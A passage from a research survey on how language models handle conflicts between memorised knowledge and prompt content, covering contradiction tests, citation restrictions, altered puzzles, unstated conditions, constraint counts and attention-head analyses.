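| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |

Jeripity Venkata did not limit the questions to facts that the models had stored, but ignorance cannot explain the 99.1% for Claude. Claude followed the false statement on all but 4 of the 450 questions, and it had answered 234 of the 450 correctly without a statement. Even if all four exceptions were among those 234, Claude followed the false statement on the other 230, or 98.3%.

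The third version revealed a difference between common and rare facts that the simple version had hidden. With the false statement alone, Claude followed it on 100% of questions about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 98.7% of those about the most-viewed third. When Claude had first given its own answer, these figures fell to 95.3% and 71.7%. GPT-5.5's figures were similar, at 94.6% and 71.0%. Common facts can therefore be harder to override than rare ones, even if a false statement alone overrides both.

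It is less certain that the earlier answer caused the drop, because the message with the contradiction also began with "New source disagrees", a warning of a dispute that the other two versions lacked. Adding those words to the simple version would show how much of the drop they cause.

DeepSeek's figure is also low because it did not always keep its own answer when it rejected the statement. In the third version, it gave neither the stored nor the false name in 25.5% of cases.

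The choice of false names matters too. Jeripity Venkata drew them at random from answers to the same kind of question, and one prompt named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Llama rejected this. It may reject such statements because they are absurd rather than because the stored answer is strong, so a tester should remove impossible substitutes or report them separately.

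### How the task changes the result

Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task. They used only questions that passed their filter for stored beliefs, and paired each with a passage that agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question was about what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believed that a boulder had made them, the plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity had, and the implausible one was that a dance party had.

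The contradiction made little difference when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. Mistral-7B scored 76.7 out of 100 on this task with agreeing passages and 77.3 with plausible contradictions. It mattered much more when the model had to choose an answer using only the passage or only its own knowledge:

| Model | Source the model should use | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
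|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Passage | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Own knowledge | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Passage | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Own knowledge | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Own knowledge | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.2 also had trouble when it had to use only the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such gap among their six models, but the gap for Qwen2.5-14B is about 46 points by their own figures.

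GPT-5.2 therefore made errors on both kinds of task. Its memorised knowledge interfered with answers that should have come from the passage, and the passage interfered with answers that should have come from memory. A single score for reliance on memory would show only one of these problems.

The gaps do not measure stored answers directly, because some errors may have matched neither the stored answer nor the passage's. An agreeing passage also makes the question easier whichever source the model uses, since it gives the same answer as the model's memory. In the fall from 89.2% to 33.7%, the model broke the instruction to ignore the passage, but a careful reader might believe those passages, because the plausible alternatives came from datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers.

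#### Why two tests of the same instruction disagree

Models almost always used only the document when Jeripity Venkata told them to, whereas GPT-5.2 showed a 31-point gap. Differences between the two tests may explain this. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that answered the question in nearly the same words, so the model only had to copy a name. Sun and colleagues' copying task was similar, and contradictions did little harm there. Their passage-only questions often required the model to rephrase or infer the answer, and the stored answer was among the options. Running both formats on one model would test this explanation.

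The results also differ when models are told to rely on their own knowledge. With that instruction and a warning that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement in only 6.1% of cases and Claude in 7.6%, but Llama followed it in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.5 in Sun and colleagues' tests. This could be because it is an older model, because they told it to ignore everything it was given but did not warn it of errors, or because their passages were longer and often more believable.

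#### Professional documents and longer texts

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on harder facts from health, psychology and economics. It kept only questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. In a multiple-choice test where a document gave a false answer, the models overall still chose that answer in most cases. GPT and Claude kept their stored answers most often. On an older benchmark with obviously false claims, the models adopted the document's answer much less often.

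The team also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. The models pointed out the conflict in nearly every case when the document was least plausible, but in only about 25% when it was most plausible. Models are therefore most likely to pass on without comment the errors that users are least likely to notice. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so testers should score both.

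In longer writing tasks, a contradiction can have only a slight effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a test in which models turned true, false or fictional data into text. The main judge, the language model Kimi K3, rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower than those from true data on a scale of 1 to 5. The effect was three to four times as large in the ratings of a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The facts were about local Czech and Slovak matters, which the models were less likely to have learned, so contradicting better-known facts might have a larger effect.

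### Differences between models and differences between tests

Some differences remain when every model is given the same test. With the false statement alone, Llama followed it 14 points less often than Claude did. When the models were instructed to use their own knowledge, DeepSeek followed the false statement more than ten times as often as GPT-5.5 did. These differences are due to the models, but only under the particular prompt used in each comparison.

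The difference between models can also depend on the test. Claude and DeepSeek were 3 points apart when given only the false statement and 32 points apart after giving their own answers. Gemini's high rate of following the false statement in the other tests is a default that an instruction can change. It followed the statement in 96.0% of cases even after giving its own answer, but in only 11.8% when told to use its own knowledge.

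Comparing results between papers is even riskier. Pythia-6.9B gave the capital it had memorised in 87% of Kim and colleagues' contradiction tests but in about 34% of Fouilhé and colleagues' tests. Both papers tested the same model on the same kind of fact, so the gap must come from the prompts, the choice of countries or the scoring.

The apparent conflict between the early papers has a similar explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that models often relied on memory when they had learned the test answers during fine-tuning and then read passages in which a name had been swapped. They found little such reliance on unfamiliar questions. Xie and colleagues found that general-purpose models rarely relied on memory when they read coherent passages, but often did once the prompt supported both the memorised answer and the contradicting one.

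In most of these designs, coherent support for a false statement makes models more likely to adopt it, and common facts are harder to override than rare ones, though some Qwen3 models are exceptions to the second finding. The effect of model size is less certain because larger models have also stored more facts. How often models give the stored answer depends so heavily on the prompt that testers should use several wordings and report the range rather than a single average.

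### Limits of the test for restrictions

A model that follows every false statement in a prompt may still break a restriction. In the standard contradiction test, the prompt contains the expected answer, so the model can succeed by repeating it. The purchasing assistant with its list of permitted firms has a harder task because it must leave out a true answer and work out which listed firm meets the request.

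The opposite result, an answer of "Warsaw", is no more informative. The model may have rejected a false claim for good reason, and it could still choose only from a list of permitted firms when a prompt gives one.

The passage-only task of Sun and colleagues comes closer. GPT-5.2's 31-point gap on this task suggests that limiting a model to one source does not fully stop it from using what it has learned. But the passage also contradicts the answer the model learned, so the task tests the restriction and the contradiction together.

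A tester can check whether a model follows the prompt or answers from memory while leaving the stored fact true. For example, a model will probably answer "Warsaw" when asked for the largest city in Poland. The tester can then ask for the largest city on a list that contains only Kraków, Łódź and Gdańsk, with their populations. Warsaw is still the largest city in the country, but the correct answer is now Kraków, and the model cannot reliably find it by repeating an arbitrary name from the prompt.

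## Testing deployed models with restrictions and altered problems

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with a rule that allowed only journal articles. Many of the best-known papers in computer science appeared at conferences, not in journals, so the rule excludes many of the papers a model is most likely to have memorised, without contradicting any fact about them.

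The prompt named one of 25 topics, such as diffusion models, and asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles with full publication details. The models had no search tool. Niimi ran each model with reasoning and with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. This gave 250 papers per setting, which twenty students then looked up on Google Scholar.

| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
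|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The last row shows what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error. One of the paper's tables gives 8.8% for the papers that GPT-5.2 invented when run without reasoning, but the count is 20 out of 250, which is 8.0%.

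Reasoning greatly reduced open violations, but it roughly doubled the share of real papers cited with false details, an error Niimi calls distortion. In one case, the model gave the correct title and authors for Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, but placed it in an IEEE journal and made up a volume and page numbers. Distortion is harder to notice than an open violation because the model keeps the paper it memorised and changes the detail that breaks the rule. A program that only checks for a journal name would accept the answer. A purchasing assistant could make the same mistake by listing an excluded firm's part under a permitted firm's name.

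Most of the drop in open violations among reasoning models was a real improvement, although the remaining errors became harder to detect. For GPT-5.2, open violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while distortions and invented papers together rose by only 8.8. For Gemini, the fall was 40 points and the rise 12. Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace open violations with distortions, but these figures support a milder conclusion.

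Memory is only the suspected cause of the violations. Niimi did not test the models without the journal rule, so it is unclear which papers each would have named in that case. Niimi also asked for famous papers, required every field to be filled in and allowed no explanation, so a model that had stored too few journal articles had no way to indicate this. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 named suitable articles in about 65% of cases, so it had stored plenty of them. But reasoning can also help a model recall facts, so the improvement may have come from better recall as well as from closer attention to the rule. A tester could separate the two by asking for famous papers without the rule and counting how many of the same conference papers the model names.

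### Well-known problems with one condition changed

A famous puzzle is a convenient test because almost any model will have memorised its solution. The tester changes one condition so that the famous answer is wrong, then checks whether the model still gives it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, gave models familiar tasks under changed rules, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, and found that they did worse.

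In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is then yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

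The team also reworded 64 of the edited puzzles. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. The logic stayed the same, and the answer was just as obvious. If a model does better on the reworded version, the familiar text must have caused some of its errors.

| Model | Original, 97 puzzles | Edited, 97 puzzles | Edited, 64 puzzles | Edited and reworded, 64 puzzles |
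|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested on the reworded puzzles did better on them, which is good evidence that memory of the original puzzles caused part of the failure. It was not the only cause, because o1 still got 41% of the reworded puzzles wrong. Some of those errors may also come from memory, if the model linked a puzzle to the original despite the new wording. The score for o3 rose by 5 points, or about three puzzles, which is too few to be sure of the effect in that model alone.

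The written solutions support the same explanation. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 answers and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In 22 of those cases for o1 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original one. A few answers contained such material but were still right, so a test that scores only the final answer would miss it. For the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the original proof instead of simply pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

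#### Whether reasoning helps

In Malek and colleagues' tests, reasoning models generally did better than others on the edited puzzles. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that reasoning often made models do worse on altered problems. They altered 84 mathematics problems, 34 of them from the American competition AIME, and wrote 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits that is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and gave the growing sequence from the original Fibonacci problem.

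The comparison is most informative for models that can run with reasoning on or off. On the altered puzzles, turning reasoning on lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3-32B and from 73.3% to 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about 66% either way.

Misreading the condition does not seem to explain the drop. Jang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution considered the conditions. Among the attempts that passed this check, Qwen3-32B was right 74.3% of the time without reasoning and 38.3% with it. They also compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on.

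Cutting the reasoning short raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Long reasoning gives a model time to work out a hard problem, but it also gives the model more chance to return to a memorised solution. This may be why reasoning helped with the journal rule, where a model only had to check each paper against one simple requirement.

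A model might also treat an altered condition as a typo, which would often be a sensible guess about a famous problem. Jang and colleagues tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below the 72.8% on the originals. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar check and reports that slight changes to problems often cut the scores of the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, by more than 60%.

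Therefore, at most some of the failures happened because models mistook the alterations for typing errors. But Jang and colleagues did not reword their altered problems, and some may be harder than the originals. Their evidence that the models relied on memory comes from the written reasoning, which supports that explanation well but does not prove it.

#### A Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer

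Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and 2026, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. One of their questions alters the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal. The contestant should then switch, because the remaining door hides the car with a probability of 2/3.

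In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestants want one particular sheep that a billionaire will pay to get back. The contestants can recognise this sheep, but the host cannot. The host opens a door chosen at random from the unchosen doors that hide sheep, and the ordinary sheep is behind it.

If the contestants first chose the valuable sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If they chose the car, also with a probability of 1/3, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep only half the time, which gives 1/6. They cannot have chosen the ordinary sheep, because it is behind the open door. The probability that they already have the valuable sheep is therefore

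(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

and they should not switch. Several models told them to switch, as in the original problem.

This is only one question, and its reasoning is difficult enough that models could get it wrong even without having memorised the original problem. Testing a version about cards or parcels, with the same probabilities, would show how much the doors and the host contribute to the errors. Avena and colleagues reworded other classic paradoxes without changing their structure, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Familiar wording therefore helps models when the memorised solution is right, so it plausibly misleads them when that solution is wrong. Some of the stronger models still named the original problem after the rewording.

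Models averaged 59% accuracy on the test's 20 counterintuitive problems, compared with 96% on 50 textbook exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning off. It concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires.

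### Conditions that the prompt leaves unstated

People often leave out conditions that seem obvious. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) names them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test described by Li and colleagues, only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

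A model can describe a question as tricky and still miss the condition. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes an assistant that called the question "trickier than it sounds" but recommended walking for everyone except people with mobility problems.

#### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues, whose couch-and-lamp pairs test whether a model notices when a condition disappears, also studied the car-wash question in seven open models. They measured

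s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Even the lowest of these makes walking about nine times as likely as driving.

The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the need for the car as a strict requirement would have a negative score at every distance to the car wash. Instead, the scores for both destinations fell similarly as the distance grew, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash scores were just lower by a roughly constant amount. The six models switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

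The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but its scores followed the same pattern. Its preference for walking was weak, at 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Changing the destination to the car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to make them negative. A model could therefore answer the car-wash question correctly without treating the condition as binding.

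These measurements show that the preference for walking short distances persists when it no longer makes sense, but they don't show where it comes from. Models could have learned it from many texts about short trips. *BrainBench* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for similar questions, on which models averaged 40%. Li and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the models, so memory is only a suspected cause. They also measured the probabilities before the models could reason, and reasoning might change the answers.

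#### Stated and unstated conditions

The car wash question is unusually hard for models because it requires an object, the car, to be at the destination. Li and colleagues wrote 142 questions with different kinds of unstated condition and tested 14 models. The models averaged 61.5% accuracy when an object had to be at the destination and 82–93% on the other kinds, such as when the business does not offer the service. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on the questions about objects.

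The team still found the weakness in July 2026, when it tested ten models on the couch-and-lamp pairs. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when an object had to be present, compared with 92–100% for other conditions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Stating the condition mainly helped the models that had missed it. It raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. The other models gained at most 7 points, but many of them were already close to 100% and had little room to improve.

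All ten models more often applied a condition that was absent than missed one that was present. They chose the more cautious action in 12–39% of cases where nothing required it, while human raters did so in about 10%.

Testers should also avoid the car-wash question. It spread so widely in 2026 that newer models may have memorised the correct answer. A new question with the same structure, such as one about taking a bicycle to a nearby repair shop, is a better test. Testers can ask it with and without a sentence that states the condition.

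### Routes in a network stored in the weights

A route planner that works from memory needs to follow conditions because roads close and timetables change. In *TransitLM*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a planner on 12.9 million route searches from Amap, a Chinese navigation platform. The data came from a single day and covered 120,845 stations and 13,666 bus and underground lines in four cities. The model received only the start, the destination and the user's request, with no map.

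The largest model trained for this task alone, with 4 billion parameters, gave a connected route in 97.0% of 10,000 test searches. Of the connected routes, 71.0% exactly matched the one the traveller had chosen. The searches came from later days, and the team removed any whose start and destination also appeared together in the main training data. The model had therefore stored a network it could use for new trips.

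That network is fixed at the time of training, so if a line later closes, its links remain in the weights. Each station has its own token in the vocabulary, so a new station would have none until the developer retrained the model. A prompt could report a closure, but the model would then have to override a stored route because of a sentence that may never have appeared in its training data.

Guo and colleagues tested four conditions: underground first, bus first, fewer transfers and shortest time. A model that follows these preferences might still fail with closures, because the training data contained 30,000 requests with the same four preferences. A memorised route may also satisfy a preference by chance, so only requests where the model's usual route breaks the preference test whether the model follows it. To test closures, the tester can say that one line on the usual route is closed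 and ask again.

#### Small errors on a stored map

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, tested how a model continues from an unexpected place. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on an invented city of 100 by 100 kilometres with 1,024 named places. The model first learned the distances and directions between pairs of places, then shortest routes described road by road. It gave exactly the right route for 83.6% of pairs whose routes it had not seen, though it had seen routes connecting each of these places to others.

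The team then took 10,000 routes that the model had planned correctly and changed one step in each.

| Change | Next road valid | Later roads valid | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 km |
| Different road | 11.9% | 62.7% | 27.0 km |
| Different distance | 58.8% | 77.7% | 20.2 km |
| Opposite direction | 43.6% | 74.9% | 56.1 km |

The change of distance is the easiest to interpret, since the model stays on the same road and only has to plan from another point on it. Even so, its next road was valid only 59% of the time. The figure for a different road may exaggerate the problem, because only two roads meet at each junction of a grid. If the new road does not pass through the current junction, the model has no clear position to continue from.

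The model recovered better when the change began and ended at junctions where many training routes had turned. Xia and colleagues conclude that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented, much as the early taxi experiments suggested about models of Manhattan. Because the training data are known, this result links performance to memory more directly than tests of commercial models do. But the team did not vary how often each junction appeared in training, so busy junctions could be easier for other reasons, such as having faster roads nearby.

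A closure could cause the same kind of failure by forcing the planner off its usual route, even though no prompt in this experiment stated a condition.

### Whether the number of conditions is the real cause

Prompts for practical tasks often contain many conditions, and a model may break one because there are too many to satisfy at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured this effect in 15 models. For each prompt, the model had to write a short text that satisfied between 1 and 12 conditions. These came from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs, words to include or a letter to avoid. Programs, not language models, checked every condition.

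The average share of conditions that the models satisfied fell gradually with the number of conditions k, and closely followed the formula

72.0% × 0.922<sup>k−1</sup>

With eight conditions, texts satisfied each condition about 41% of the time on average, but only 5.7% of texts satisfied all eight. Failures on different conditions were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the separate chances. For example, a model that satisfies each of eight conditions 90% of the time satisfies all eight about 43% of the time. This calculation has to use the rates for one model and one set of conditions. Raising the overall average of 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, because the average mixes strong and weak models and easy and hard conditions.

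GPT-5.5 satisfied every condition in at least half of its texts when given up to six conditions, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three conditions or fewer. The top two models are newer than any in the journal and puzzle experiments, so later models may satisfy more conditions. Some of the low scores also reflect missing or misused answer tags. The programs were supposed to check only the text inside the tags, but when the tags were missing, they checked the whole response, which could include the model's reasoning. Kimi K2.6 used the tags properly only 67% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%.

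Vasileva's conditions mostly concern the form of a text, and few rule out a particular stored answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can break conditions for reasons unrelated to memorised relations. This result cannot explain the errors on the edited puzzles, where changing one number made models fail an easy problem and rewording it helped. The journal experiment is less clear, because its prompt also required ten entries, a fixed data format, a confidence rating for each paper and no empty fields. But those requirements were the same with and without reasoning, while open violations by GPT-5.2 fell from 74.8% to 13.2%, so the number of requirements alone cannot explain the violations.

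#### Models that can repeat the conditions they break

A model may also lose track of conditions during a long conversation. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026; first released as *Models Recall What They Violate*) tested this with 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm conditions and a list of forbidden moves. Seven models wrote a research proposal and revised it over six turns as the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model separately to restate the conditions.

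The models could nearly always restate the conditions correctly, with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but many of their final proposals still departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations in which a model restated the conditions correctly but did not fully respect them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

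These rates depend heavily on the judge and on whether small departures count. In about 91% of the cases Claude found, the proposal only stretched a condition. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Proposals followed the conditions better when the user only wrote "Continue" for the same number of turns, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of the departures.

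The models restated the brief correctly, so they probably had not forgotten or misread it. The number of conditions did not predict how far a proposal departed from the brief, but a range of five to eight is too narrow to rule out the effect that Vasileva measured. The most obvious cause is the user's later requests, since adding a component can easily break a limit on cost or scope. Kruthof does not claim to know the mechanism. The experiment could not detect whether the models were falling back on familiar research designs, so it gives no direct evidence about memory.

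#### Separating the two causes

A tester can measure the effects of memory and of the number of conditions with four versions of the same question. Two versions contain a single condition, which either leaves the stored answer correct or rules it out. The other two add the same seven unrelated conditions to each. The program scores only whether the answer satisfies the original condition. The following figures are invented to show how to read the results:

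| Number of conditions | Stored answer still correct | Stored answer ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 70% |
| Eight | 80% | 55% |

Ruling out the stored answer lowers the score by 25 points in both rows, and adding seven conditions lowers it by 15 points in both columns. If the bottom-right score were 30% instead of 55%, the extra conditions would also have made the model more likely to give its stored answer. In that case, a test with short prompts would underestimate the error rate in a task with long ones.

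## Locating the source of an answer inside the model

A model's memorised answer can also be one that the prompt allows. If a prompt lists Warsaw among several Polish cities and the model answers "Warsaw", it may have taken the name from the list or recalled it. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the source directly by recording or changing the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

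### How information reaches the answer

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates:

x<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> = x<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ−1</sup> + a<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> + m<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>

Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is the vector for token i after layer ℓ. The feed-forward update m uses only the token's own vector, while the attention update a brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

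Several attention heads produce the attention update. Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then multiplies the tokens' vectors by a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" A head that puts most of its weight on "London" can copy that name to the end of the prompt. A head that puts most of its weight on "Poland" can instead copy what earlier layers have added to that token, which may include Warsaw.

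The simplest way to follow this process is to read the intermediate layers. A method called the logit lens applies the model's final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer, showing which answer is already most probable at that point. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on their 31 models, with 500 prompts about capitals for each version of the test. They compared the probabilities of the prompt's capital and the stored one after every layer. In all four model families, these probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The choice may still begin earlier, because the first layers could hold the relevant information in a form that the final conversion cannot decode.

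Attribution examines single heads. Because the updates add up, researchers can calculate how much one head's output adds to the scores for "Warsaw" and "London". The difference shows which answer the head favours, but it excludes any effect the head has through later layers.

Switching a head off also captures those later effects. The tester sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks whether the answer changes. Since damage to almost any part of a network could change an answer, the tester should also switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads as a control.

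Path patching swaps a head's output for the one it produces on a slightly different prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used three runs for this. They first ran the normal prompt and saved the output of every head. They then ran a version with a meaningless placeholder instead of the false capital and saved those outputs too. Finally, they ran the normal prompt again with every head fixed at its first output, except for one head, which received its output from the second run. The head's score is the average over all prompts of

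(p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>m</sub>) − (p′<sub>c</sub> − p′<sub>m</sub>)

where p<sub>c</sub> and p<sub>m</sub> are the normal probabilities of the prompt's answer and the stored answer, and p′<sub>c</sub> and p′<sub>m</sub> are the same probabilities after the swap. A high score means that the head passes on the false capital from the prompt.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues used attribution to compare the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B and chose one in layer 15 that promoted memorised capitals. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of prompt answers across all their prompts about capitals rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of stored answers fell from 43% to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's contribution to the stored answer rather than just removing it. Strengthening the head raised the share of stored answers only to about 50%.

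This head seems to specialise in geography. The words it promoted most were largely geographical, and the same change failed on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers subjects such as companies and their products. The shares of stored answers and prompt answers both fell on that dataset, and the model gave more answers that matched neither.

Jin and colleagues labelled two groups among the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL: "memory heads", the 5% that contributed most to stored answers, and "context heads", the 5% that contributed most to answers from the prompt. Both kinds were in the middle and late layers. The team suggested that the two roles are mutually exclusive, but noted that the heads may also have other functions.

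They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to particular words. When the model was answering from memory, blocking the false capital made the stored answer more likely, while blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The false statement therefore helped the model recall the true capital.

When the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention showed that the model was now copying the true capital from the prompt, although the memorization ratio would have counted these answers as recalled from memory.

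#### Heads that change roles

Later work found that the same part of a model can play both roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off parts of the small model Gemma-2B while it answered questions about capitals. The prompts contained either no false statement, a one-sentence contradiction or a coherent false passage. Only six of the model's 26 attention blocks had the same effect in all three cases. Removing them made the stored answer more likely.

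The table shows the four attention heads for which switching off the head most raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a one-sentence contradiction. The figures are the changes in probability, in percentage points, when the team switched off each head.

| Head | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, passage | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
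| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

The last two heads supported the stored answer when the contradiction was one sentence long and the prompt's answer when it was a passage. The paper calls all four heads "context heads", but under Jin and colleagues' definition, a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer would be a "memory head". Comparing lists of heads from different papers therefore requires checking what happens when each head is turned off.

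The effects of changing several heads also don't add up. With a coherent false passage, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most useful component raised it to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a change in an early layer alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

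A tester should therefore identify heads using the same kind of prompt as the task. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods that control how models use a supplied text, likewise chose how many heads to switch off for each dataset separately.

### The same heads before and after instruction tuning

Many of these head experiments used base models, while most people use instruction-tuned ones. *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. If tuning rewires a model, different heads should control whether its answers come from the prompt or from memory. The same heads should keep that role, with different strengths, if tuning only gates the model.

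The team used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In a second version, a short passage supported the false statement, for example by saying that Messi had joined the NBA. The first four columns of figures show the context-following rate. The last two show how many percentage points that rate changed when the team switched off the five most important context heads, using prompts with a one-sentence contradiction.

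| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned | Heads off, base | Heads off, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% | −31 | −10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% | −41 | −12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% | −83 | −34 |

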